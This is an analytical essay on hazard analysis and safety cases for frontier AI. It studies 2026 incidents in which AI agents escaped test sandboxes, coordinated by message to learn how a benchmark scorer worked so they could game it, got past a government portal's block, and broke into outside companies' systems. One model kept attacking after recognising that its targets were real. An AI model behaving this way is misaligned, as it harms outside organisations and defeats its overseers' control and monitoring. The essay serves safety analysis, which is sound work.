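If group B did much better than group A, the wider boundary would be the reason, and developers could get much of the benefit by asking their existing teams to look beyond the model. If group C did better than B, that would be evidence for starting from losses, although fault trees differ from capability tests in other ways. If group D did better than C, that would be evidence for treating accidents as failures of control.

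The researchers would hide some flaws in the system beforehand. People who favour each approach should contribute equal numbers of flaws, since an STPA enthusiast would probably choose a check that two employees each expect the other to do, while a specialist in capability testing might choose a sandbox that only an unusually skilled agent could escape. Judges who don't know which method a team used would decide which flaws it had found. Teams should lose points for false alarms and submit only their ten most important recommendations, so that no team could win by writing the longest list.

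Planted flaws may be unrealistic, so the researchers should also use some real ones. To avoid the bias in the FAA project, all the teams would have to analyse a new system before anyone fixed problems that any team had found. The researchers could then record every problem that appeared over the next year and check which teams had predicted it.

The reliability of a comparison between methods depends heavily on how many teams use each one. Suppose there are 20 hidden flaws, and STPA teams find 12 on average while capability-first teams find nine. Results will also vary among teams using the same method, perhaps with a standard deviation of three flaws, so that about two-thirds of teams come within three of their group's average. With only one team per method, as in the study of the braking system, a gap of three or more would appear about half the time even if the methods were equally good.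 With 17 teams per method, researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

Four groups of 17 teams, with three people per team working for two weeks, would take 408 person-weeks, or about eight years of work for one person. That's a lot for a university department, but small compared with what frontier developers spend on a single model. Persuading a company to show outsiders how its internal controls work would be harder. A simulated company would avoid that problem, but it might leave out the shortcuts and misunderstandings that STPA is supposed to be good at finding.

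A second stage could test whether the recommendations prevent harm. The researchers would make a separate copy of the system for each team, apply that team's ten recommendations, and let the agent work in every copy for several weeks while testers tried to cause accidents. They could then count losses as well as flaws, and see whether a recommendation had made something else worse, for example by slowing an urgent repair.

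Even this would miss abilities that no one suspects, since nobody can plant them, and a slow loss of human influence over the economy, which a few weeks in a simulated company wouldn't reveal.

An experiment comparing loss-first and capability-first teams might not produce an overall winner. Sulaman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Stålhane and Sindre compared FMEA with misuse cases, a method that describes how someone could use a system wrongly. Misuse cases were better for problems in how people interact with a system, and FMEA was better for problems in its inner workings. If loss-first and capability-first teams also differed in the kinds of flaws they found best, developers would learn more from the flaws each team missed than from the average scores.

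## The AI agent incidents of 2026 as a test of both approaches

Between April and July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside organisations' systems during training or testing. Nobody arranged these incidents to favour either approach, as researchers could if they planted the flaws themselves. The companies' capability lists were already public, and so was one loss-first analysis of a frontier AI company, which Carlucci and colleagues had published in June.

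### What happened, and who was harmed

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it relied on an isolated environment to keep the agents off the internet. The agents escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July.

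According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, and took credentials, some private data and four private code repositories. They also misused accounts or applications belonging to customers of two other companies, but OpenAI's own customers lost nothing.

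Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. The agents looked for a way to fool the automated scorer, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. Most already had the answer they were supposed to find, but they expected the scorer to reject it because they hadn't obtained it in the intended way.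 OpenAI's scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, the earliest in April, in which its models got into the real systems of three organisations. Each model had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, it was in a simulation with no internet access. It did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

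The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name matched that of the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further in. The model had considered whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it wasn't.
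- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The third case is known only from news accounts of what OpenAI and Australian officials have said. In June, an OpenAI agent was looking for information about public medical spending on a government portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the portal blocked one of the agent's requests, and that the agent got around the block and opened files that weren't public. The portal holds aggregated statistics, and neither OpenAI nor the government has found that the agent saw any patient's records. The known harm is therefore to the government, which lost control over who could read its files.

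| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's evaluations | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed capability involved | Hacking | Hacking, by basic techniques | Hacking; the skill required is unclear |
| Threshold declared crossed at the time | Not Critical; OpenAI's report gives no level for either model | None; Anthropic's July policy has no threshold for hacking | Unclear; the news accounts don't identify the model |
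| Loss, and who bore it | Private code, data and credentials; Hugging Face and customers of two other companies | Credentials, private data and control of systems; three organisations and others that ran the malicious software | Confidentiality of government files; the Australian government |
| Hazard | Agents with orders to attack can reach outside systems while their safeguards are off | Test machines have internet access that the testers don't know about | An agent keeps seeking an answer on a live site that has refused it access |
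| Controller that should have acted | OpenAI's incident responders and their leaders | Anthropic and Irregular | OpenAI staff responsible for the run |
| Feedback missing or late | Staff saw warning signs from late May, but leaders didn't know what they meant | Nobody had properly checked for internet access or was watching the logs in real time | OpenAI learned of the access in August and told Australia on 10 September |

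### The ability was on the list

OpenAI's list included cybersecurity as one of its three tracked areas, and OpenAI was measuring that ability when the agents used it on a real company.

The thresholds worked less well. OpenAI gave its first Critical rating in September, to Astra. By then the July agents had found several unknown flaws and combined them to attack a company's live systems, without a person directing them. That is close to OpenAI's description of a Critical capability, but OpenAI wrote the threshold for a model, and here hundreds of agents pooled their work. METR found that the agents reached milestones none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own task to run experiments that would inform the others.

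A benchmark that scores each agent separately would miss this. An agent with an impossible task should score zero however skilled it is, yet agents with such tasks helped break into Hugging Face. The 2023 list from Shevlane and colleagues also omits the ability to work with other copies of a model, though the European Commission's chapter mentions interactions between AI systems.

Anthropic tested its models for hacking, but its policy in force in July had no threshold for it. A threshold would probably have made little difference. Anthropic reports that its models exploited weaknesses such as poor passwords and found no complex flaws. A model well below any sensible threshold could have done the same damage if someone had told it to attack and left it connected to the internet.

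### The test was the dangerous place

Developers test a model before deciding which safeguards it needs. This leaves the test itself unprotected, because the model may already have the dangerous ability being tested for. In a cyber evaluation, testers also remove safeguards and tell the model to attack something, so the evaluation may be the most dangerous use of the model before its release.

A capability-first developer can fix this without giving up its method. It can assume an untested model has crossed the threshold until the results show otherwise, and contain the test accordingly. OpenAI did something similar with Astra in August, when it tightened security because it couldn't rule out a Critical level. If OpenAI had applied the same rule to the research model in July, the agents would have found it harder to escape.

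OpenAI didn't have to remove every safeguard to get a valid score. A classifier that blocks hacking requests would have spoiled the measurement, but OpenAI could have run a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff without affecting it. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that they weren't running on these evaluations.

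The setting also affected what the agents tended to do. After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software used in OpenAI's products. This result is preliminary and comes from the company's own test, but it suggests that a model's score for hacking ability is a poor predictor of whether it will attack an outsider.

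Defenders of capability lists can point out that nobody is known to have died or been injured in any of these incidents. OpenAI's thresholds are designed for much larger harms, so a smaller one doesn't show that they failed. But the size of the loss depended heavily on the target. The agents went to Hugging Face because they expected to find useful material there. If they had expected to find it on a hospital's servers, they could have interrupted patients' treatment using the same abilities.

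### How the loss-first analysis did

One of the hazards Carlucci and colleagues list is that safeguards don't match a model's actual capabilities. This was plainly true at OpenAI, so they deserve some credit. But it would be true of almost any serious incident in which a model got past its safeguards, which makes it a weak prediction.

Carlucci and colleagues warn that a new model can change agents' behavior overnight while the monitoring is still designed for the old model, especially if the company uses the new model internally before it has finished testing it. OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, but the model's isolated environment was based on the company's understanding of the threat before it had such a model.

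They also listed agents that work faster than people can oversee them. The times in OpenAI's technical report show how far this applies:

| Event in July (UTC) | Time | Hours since the agents reached the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet from the rebuilt environment | 8 July, 00:06 | 0 |
| A Hugging Face server first discloses secrets | 11 July, 04:38 | 76.5 |
| An alert reaches OpenAI | 19 July, 12:03 | 276 |
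| OpenAI begins stopping the evaluations | 19 July, 17:37 | 281.5 |

Once it had the alert, OpenAI took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. So if someone had noticed the internet access within 71 hours, OpenAI could have acted before Hugging Face lost anything. A person reading a daily report could have noticed it in that time. OpenAI missed this first chance because nobody was looking, not because the agents were too quick. The agents were fast later on, when they went from running code on one Hugging Face server to administrative access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

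The best match is about who can stop a model. In the companies' public documents, Carlucci and colleagues had found a power to pause or restrict a model with nobody named to use it. OpenAI had three chances to use that power before the break-in:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet against the rules.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary.
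- On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over the internal service they were using to communicate. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and the cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

In June the on-call staff didn't give the stop command when agents were misusing a shared service, and in July the evaluations restarted too early. Both are the kind of unsafe control action that STPA is used to find. The June responders had the relevant facts but misjudged them, whereas the leaders of the July response didn't know how much the agents were communicating or why it mattered, although other staff had seen it. A longer list of capabilities wouldn't have helped in either case.

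The analysis also missed a great deal. Carlucci and colleagues drew the boundary around the developer and listed only the developer's losses, so their analysis would not have led a reader to Hugging Face. Their scenario was a coding agent working on the company's own software. It included no evaluation team or outside supplier like Irregular, and it had only one box for the agent, so it couldn't show agents influencing each other. They also assumed that the company monitored its internal agents, which was wrong for the evaluations where it mattered most.

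One of their losses did occur inside the boundary. On 19 July, agents gained full administrative control of an OpenAI research cluster, which fits "loss of human agency or control over internal infrastructure". Preventing this loss might also have protected Hugging Face as a side effect, since the agents first had to get past OpenAI's internal controls. It wouldn't have helped in Anthropic's tests, where the internet connection was already open.

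A team that added "our models harm someone outside the company" to its list of losses would have had a better chance. Tracing that loss backwards leads fairly quickly to situations where a model has both the ability and the instructions to attack, most obviously cyber evaluations. At Anthropic, the next step would have been to ask who checks that the test machines are offline. Because two companies were involved, this is the same sort of question as who checks the dose in the hospital.

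### What hindsight adds

That analysis is easy to construct in hindsight. One of the attack's investigators published an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. An ordinary hazard analysis team is unlikely to have predicted 700 agents cooperating to learn how a scorer worked if the attack surprised even someone who studies AI risk for a living.

But instead of predicting that, the team would only have needed to ask what would happen if an agent got out. OpenAI already knew this was possible. Its technical report lists uncontrolled network activity and poor visibility into what a model does online among the risks its controls were supposed to address. So OpenAI had identified the hazard but lacked a good answer to the follow-up question in STPA, which is how anyone would detect it and respond if the first barrier failed.

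Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Suppose that one in 50 alerts like the one on 27 June comes before a serious incident. Responders who let the run continue will be right 49 times out of 50, and each time they'll have more reason to think that such alerts are harmless. An analyst can still argue that they should stop the run, because delaying an evaluation by a day does far less harm than a break-in. But that argument depends on comparing the harm from each mistake, not on the alert alone. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs, which is true but leaves out how many similar signs came to nothing.

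Outsiders can't yet judge this part well. METR studied how the agents behaved, but not OpenAI's own investigation or planned remedies, so the account of what staff knew and decided comes mostly from OpenAI. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. A loss-first analyst would also want them to find out why the on-call staff thought it was safe to continue.

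### What the companies changed

OpenAI paused some training and withdrew the research model. It now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in all reinforcement learning and evaluations where the agents have tools and the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in Astra's class, the rule applies whenever they have tools. The rule combines the two approaches, because a model's capability determines when it applies, but its requirements concern who monitors the agents and what those monitors can see.

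The company also shifted the burden of proof for the most severe alerts. Staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the responders confirmed that the activity was real and let it continue. Under the new rule they would have been expected to pause it if the alert counted as severe. OpenAI is building tools to stop evaluations across the whole company. It has also promised to specify who can halt a run and who can approve restarting it, which is the gap that Carlucci and colleagues found in the public documents.

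OpenAI is also putting high-risk work behind two independent layers of network isolation, so that one flaw shouldn't be enough for a model to get out. It is training models to stop and report when a task is broken or impossible, and to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority over them.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been enough time, given how long the response took. But OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour while investigating the incident, so the estimate may overstate how well they would detect the next one, which may look different.

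Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. It plans to monitor test transcripts continuously and to check its suppliers' environments more rigorously. Occasional spot checks would have been a poor substitute for continuous monitoring, because a random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six harmful ones. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident database, adds that Anthropic temporarily halted some training and made organisational changes.

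Anthropic regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information about where they were. This is fair for the research model, which stopped when it learned the truth, but less so for Opus 4.7, which didn't. Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that the newest model behaved best, but acknowledges that three models in three different situations aren't a controlled comparison. In any case, a company can't rely on a model to notice its testers' mistakes.

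Neither the affected organisations that Anthropic reached nor the Australian government had noticed the intrusions, so they depended on the developers to tell them. Hugging Face, however, itself detected the break-in to its systems and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its agents were involved. OpenAI's plan of 26 August included clearer responsibility for notifying the people affected by an incident, but OpenAI did not send its notice about the Medicare portal until 15 days later, and sent it to a general email inbox. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Sam Altman about the delay in notifying Australia, and that Australia's investigation will also examine why the government's own systems failed to detect the agent.

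## Using losses to set thresholds, risk models and safety cases

OpenAI was already measuring its agents' hacking ability when the agents broke into Hugging Face. Its thresholds described what a model could do but didn't limit how likely such a break-in could become. A developer could instead start by setting a limit on the likelihood of that loss, then work out how capable a model can be before the risk exceeds it. That level of capability would become the threshold, and the developer would test whether a model had reached it.

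### From a tolerable risk to a capability threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends starting from losses rather than capabilities. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. OpenAI's definition of severe harm and California's figure of 50 casualties specify a severity but no limit on its probability.

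A regulator or developer first sets a risk threshold. Analysts then build a risk model, which describes the paths from an AI model's capabilities to harm and how likely each path is. Finally, they find the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold, and this level becomes the capability threshold. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues thought that AI companies mostly skipped estimating likelihoods and asked only whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm.

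All the numbers in the following example are invented. The loss is "patients die because a hospital's computers stop working". Attackers using a certain model try to shut down a hospital ten times a year, and each successful attack kills 20 people. The regulator will tolerate an average of two deaths a year, which is one successful attack every ten years. If p is the attackers' chance of success, the limit is reached when:

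attempts per year × chance of success × deaths per success = tolerable deaths per year

10 × p × 20 = 2

p = 0.01

The threshold is therefore a 1% success rate for attackers using the model. We can use the same equation to work out how effective safeguards must be. If a model would let attackers succeed 4% of the time, eight people a year would die on average, so safeguards would have to prevent three-quarters of the successful attacks to bring the rate down to 1%.

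The answer depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well:

| Assumption | Attempts per year | Deaths per success | Success rate that reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original guess | 10 | 20 | 1% |
| Fewer attempts | 2 | 20 | 5% |
| More attempts | 50 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Fewer attempts, milder attacks | 2 | 5 | 20% |
| More attempts, worse attacks | 50 | 80 | 0.05% |

Uncertainty about the number of attempts moves the threshold by a factor of 25 on its own, and by a factor of 400 when combined with uncertainty about the deaths.

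Suppose the analysts think that two attempts a year and 50 are equally likely. The expected number of deaths depends on the average number of attempts, which is 26, so the threshold should be about 0.4%. The analysts might instead compromise on ten attempts, which is five times the low figure and a fifth of the high one, but the resulting 1% threshold would be too high. The number of attempts may also depend on the model. If easier attacks attract twice as many attackers, the original 1% threshold falls to 0.5%.

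A very low threshold is also hard to test. To show with 95% confidence that a success rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 independent attempts with no successes, and to show that it is below 0.05%, they need about 6,000.

Attackers already shut down hospitals without AI, and for risks like this Koessler and colleagues would usually apply the limit to the increase that AI causes. If attackers already succeed 0.4% of the time, the threshold in the original example becomes 1.4%. The right baseline for measuring the increase is less clear. Suppose five developers each release a model that raises the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, and each measures the increase from the rate just before its own release. All five stay within the limit, but together they add 4.5 points, or nine deaths a year. Fixing the baseline at one date would avoid this, but the developers would then have to agree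 on how to share the allowed increase.

A limit on a loss has to cover every route to it. American regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three rocket launch dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. AI companies' capability thresholds resemble the old system. A company that allowed two deaths a year for each of five dangerous capabilities would be accepting ten deaths a year, perhaps without realizing it. With a single limit on deaths, it would have to add up the risks from all the routes. It could include only the routes it knew about, which is one reason to do a hazard analysis first.

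No calculation can determine how much risk is tolerable. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found limits on the annual probability ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the limit. Whoever sets it, a company that must stay under it has a reason to produce low risk estimates. One remedy they suggest is to have different people estimate different steps of an attack, so that no one can easily manipulate the overall estimate.

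Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them, and that companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds. That seems right when the estimate could be off by a factor of 400. The calculation is still useful because it shows which numbers matter. In this example, finding out how often people attack hospitals would improve the threshold more than another round of model tests.

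### Risk models for cyberattacks

The equation gives a success rate for attackers, but testers measure benchmark scores, so someone has to connect the two. Mylius cites a 2025 framework by Campos and colleagues that recommends borrowing systematic risk modelling from other safety-critical industries. Several people at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, have tried this for cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of different attacks, built using the method from a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

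Each model describes a type of attacker, target and attack, such as a criminal group that locks a small company's files and demands a ransom. The attackers in the nine models range from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to governments that steal secrets. Murray and colleagues estimate the yearly damage in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt.

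One way to estimate an attack's chance of success is to split it into steps, such as getting into the network and moving between its computers. The attacker has to succeed at every step. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 60% chance of success. The whole attack then succeeds 7.8% of the time. If AI raises one step to 90%, that rises to 11.7%. If AI instead raises every step to 70%, it more than doubles, to 16.8%. A test that looked for a large improvement in any one skill could miss these smaller improvements across all five steps.

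Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, mostly using data from before criminals widely used AI. They then asked experts how the factors would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. For one of the nine attacks, nine cybersecurity specialists gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. For all nine, the team used language models to simulate experts. A computer then drew a value for each factor from the range each expert had given, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times to produce a range for the total.

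In seven of the nine models, the AI of 2025 increased the expected damage. No single factor explained most of the increase. AI seemed to help attackers make more attempts as well as better ones, which a test of skill alone wouldn't reveal.

The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. The specialists disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The language models gave lower estimates of total risk than the specialists did, and with more certainty, which is a problem if they are used in place of experts. Both benchmarks consist of hacking tasks, but the team had to use them even for steps that depend on deceiving people. Once a model can solve every task in both, its score will no longer distinguish it from a more dangerous model.

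The choice of scenarios limits the models too. Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that have been common and dropped those that seemed unrealistic. This is sensible for estimating damage from known crimes, but it makes the method unlikely to find a new hazard. All nine models begin with a human attacker or a government, so none would have covered 700 agents breaking into a company to learn how a scorer worked.

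### Probabilities and loss of control

STPA has the opposite weakness. It could have led a team to ask what would happen if agents escaped from a test, but it doesn't produce a probability, so nobody can put its results straight into the equation. An engineer choosing among 30 loss scenarios may reasonably want to know which are likely.

Mylius replies that the data for such estimates are sparse and the possible harm is severe, so experts' qualitative judgement may be the best method available. Quantitative methods can fail for events without a precedent. This reply is most convincing for loss of control, since no AI has yet caused a catastrophe by escaping human control. The record is too short to show whether the yearly chance of such a catastrophe is closer to one in a hundred or one in a million.

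A record of smaller incidents now exists. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Koessler and colleagues wanted companies to collect this kind of data. It could help analysts estimate how often agents exceed their permissions, if OpenAI also reports how many runs it examined. It would be much less useful for estimating how often an escape leads to a disaster, because that depends on the agents' goals and what they can reach.

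Still, a missing record is a problem for both methods. A company that releases a model has accepted some probability of a loss, even if no one wrote it down. The company can also measure parts of a loss scenario when it can't measure the whole. If an analysis shows that safety depends on the person on duty stopping an agent within ten minutes, the company can stage 100 alarms at random times and count the failures. An analyst could use STPA to identify the step worth measuring, then put the result into a risk model. But the analyst couldn't just multiply such results together if people rely on each other, as the doctor and the pharmacist did.

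### Building a safety case from losses

A developer also has to convince other people that the risk is acceptable, and can set out the argument in a safety case. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) propose safety cases as one way for developers to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Safety cases usually follow an order close to that of loss-first analysis. In a 2024 framework, Clymer and colleagues specify the unacceptable outcomes before they assess the parts of the system.

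Mylius shows how the results of an STPA could fill in each level of a safety case. The main claim is that the system is safe to use in a certain setting. The case supports this by claiming that it prevents each loss, supports those claims by claiming that it prevents each hazard, and continues down to evidence about particular safeguards. For the hospital that uses a model to draft prescriptions, one branch might look like this:

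| Level of the safety case | Source in STPA | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | System boundary | The hospital can safely use the model to draft prescriptions |
| Claim about a loss | Loss | No patient dies or suffers serious injury from treatment |
| Claim about a hazard | Hazard | No approved order exceeds the safe dose for the patient's weight |
| Claim about a command | Unsafe control action | The doctor doesn't approve an order when the dose exceeds the safe limit |
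| Claim about a cause | Loss scenario | Nobody mistakes a weight in pounds for one in kilograms |
| Evidence | Safety constraint | Every scale reads in kilograms, and staff check this monthly |

If the hospital buys a new scale, a reviewer can find the evidence it affects and follow the branch upwards to see which claims are now in doubt. A developer could do the same when a new model is better at hacking than the last one.

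The structure can also make a weak argument look complete. The branch in the table is sound within its scope, but it would not protect against the employee with a grudge. "No patient dies" is also too absolute for any hospital to prove. In its sketches of safety cases, Anthropic says that the ideal conclusion is a bound on the probability of catastrophe, and a risk threshold can set that bound. The claim would then be that deaths from treatment errors stay below a stated rate, and each branch would get a share of that rate.

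Small chances of error also add up in long arguments. If a safety case depends on 40 claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 33% chance that at least one is wrong. A good design can tolerate a few wrong claims because another safeguard catches the problem, so reviewers should look hardest at claims that several branches of the argument share.

### What Mylius tested

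Mylius wanted to know whether frontier AI needs a more systematic hazard analysis than developers now use, and whether STPA could provide it. He started from a safety case sketch by Korbak and colleagues about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The developer doesn't know whether it can trust the agent and worries that it might leak confidential work. Monitoring software and human auditors check what the agent does.

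Mylius listed six losses, all from the company's point of view, and worked from 18 hazards. He then followed one loss and one hazard through the remaining steps and examined four unsafe control actions in detail. The causes he found were technical, human and organisational. In one scenario, staff detect a problem but delay shutting the agent down because the company wants the research finished and the security team lacks the authority to insist. These causes weren't explicit in the sketch, and he argues that addressing them would strengthen its safety case.

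This is weak evidence that STPA is better than other methods. Korbak and colleagues never meant their sketch to be exhaustive, so a second analyst could probably have added to it with any careful procedure. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes, and he chose the four unsafe control actions as illustrations. He also analysed a scenario on paper, not a working company. He did show that someone can use STPA to check the coverage of a safety case written by other people.

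He also describes how the results could feed into the rest of a company's safety policy. If an unsafe control action depends on what the model can do, the company needs a capability threshold. If the controls work only while a capability stays within some limit, the company needs an evaluation. It may also need an emergency procedure for an unsafe control action.

The earlier invented example of a coding agent can supply a capability threshold, an evaluation and an emergency procedure. The safety team took 46 minutes to stop the agent, and the harm became irreversible after 60 actions. The team can prevent irreversible harm only if the agent takes fewer than 60 actions in 46 minutes, or about 1.3 a minute. This threshold is derived from a loss and doesn't require a probability estimate. The evaluation would measure how fast a new model works on the company's own tasks before staff start using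 it. The emergency procedure would name the person who stops the agent and set a time limit for the decision. If the company cut its response time to eight minutes, the threshold would rise to 7.5 actions a minute.

A threshold of this kind applies to a model together with its safeguards, so the company would have to recalculate it whenever either changed. It would also be useless for a model sold to thousands of customers whose response times the developer doesn't know. The developer would still need thresholds like its current ones for such a model.

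Analysts can also update the hazard analysis when a model evaluation corrects their beliefs about what the model can do, or when reports of real incidents show that a control they relied on doesn't work. Mylius suggests that companies share their loss scenarios with governments, which could use them to rehearse for a serious incident. After a real incident, investigators could use the same control structure to work out which commands went wrong.

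### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Most writing about safety cases, including the paper by Feakins and colleagues, is about deployment. The July incident happened during an evaluation, before the company had deployed anything, and OpenAI's proposal of 28 September 2026 applies earlier, during training.

The proposal covers technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes many of its measures. Under the proposal, developers should clean their training data so that they don't reward models for cheating. They should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set limits on this that would block further progress if exceeded. They should use partly trained versions of the model to attack the environment meant to contain it. They should store records of agents' actions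 in a form no one can alter, and a live monitor should alert the person on duty and automatically pause a run before it causes harm.

Several of these measures would have helped in July. An automatic pause speeds up the response because nobody has to decide first, and tamper-proof records protect the feedback that investigators need. But a developer could adopt every measure without arguing that together they are enough. To make a safety case, the developer would have to state which losses the measures prevent and how likely those losses remain. OpenAI presents the measures as initial guidelines and acknowledges that safety cases for AI may not become as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. The guidelines also don't cover deployment, inside or outside the company.

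OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, three days after the proposal. It had first set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments, and it fixed the unknown flaws they found. This is a good use of a capability test in a safety case because it addresses a specific claim, that the model can't reach the internet from this environment. Most of the evidence still comes from the company itself. According to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

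By 18 November, OpenAI had reported that it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It said its new requirements slow model releases.

### What adoption would cost

Delay may be the largest drawback, and it is hard to separate from the burden of the safeguards themselves. The analysis alone seems to take fairly little work. Mylius proposes a pilot with one or two people applying STPA to a single threat model, and he points to Google's small pilot as a sign that the method can produce useful results early. He thinks someone who already works in system safety could learn enough in a few weeks. That estimate is optimistic if the project also needs an expert facilitator.

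Even so, the safeguards cost far more than the analysts. If the computing that OpenAI monitors cost $1 billion a year (an invented figure), its estimated 20% overhead for monitoring would be $200 million. Two analysts at $500,000 each would add half a percent to that bill, and would be worth it if they improved the monitoring slightly. A full safety case would take more work, since Anthropic expects that one could easily run to hundreds of pages. Parts of the analysis can be reused for the next model if someone checks that they still apply.

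Access to information may be a harder problem than money. An analyst needs to know who can stop a run, how long alerts go unanswered and which checks people skip when they are busy. Mylius recommends asking the people who know the system in detail, and he wants a trial on a real system with its developers' help. Employees may be reluctant to describe shortcuts that make them look careless. The company may also not want outsiders to see the full result, and a regulator that reviewed only a summary would have to trust that the analysis described the system accurately.

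A long analysis can also distract people from the worst harms. A team that has to close 200 findings may begin with the easy ones, and a long document can reassure managers who haven't read it. Mylius cites the Nimrod Review, an inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft in Afghanistan, for the lesson that safety work should lead to action. He proposes limiting the work to priority losses. The team still draws a detailed control structure but examines only the unsafe control actions that could lead to those losses. If threat modelling has already identified hazards of particular concern, he would concentrate on preventing those rather than try to cover everything.

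This works better when the losses have different causes. In the analysis by Carlucci and colleagues, a team that made the loss of human control its only priority would have dropped just one of the eight hazards. All four hazards that Mylius publishes could lead to his own priority loss, the theft of intellectual property. To save much work, a team would also have to choose among hazards, which requires some idea of how likely and severe they are. Rough estimates from a risk model would be enough for this, even if they were far too uncertain to set a threshold.

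If a company sets priorities early and analyses only the harms its experts already fear most, it is much less likely to find one they have overlooked. It could still find some of these by first tracing every loss through a coarse, one-page control structure, then analysing only the worst losses in detail. Mylius's pilot would show whether the effort was worthwhile, because he asks the company to record the hours spent and compare the findings with what its existing methods had already found.
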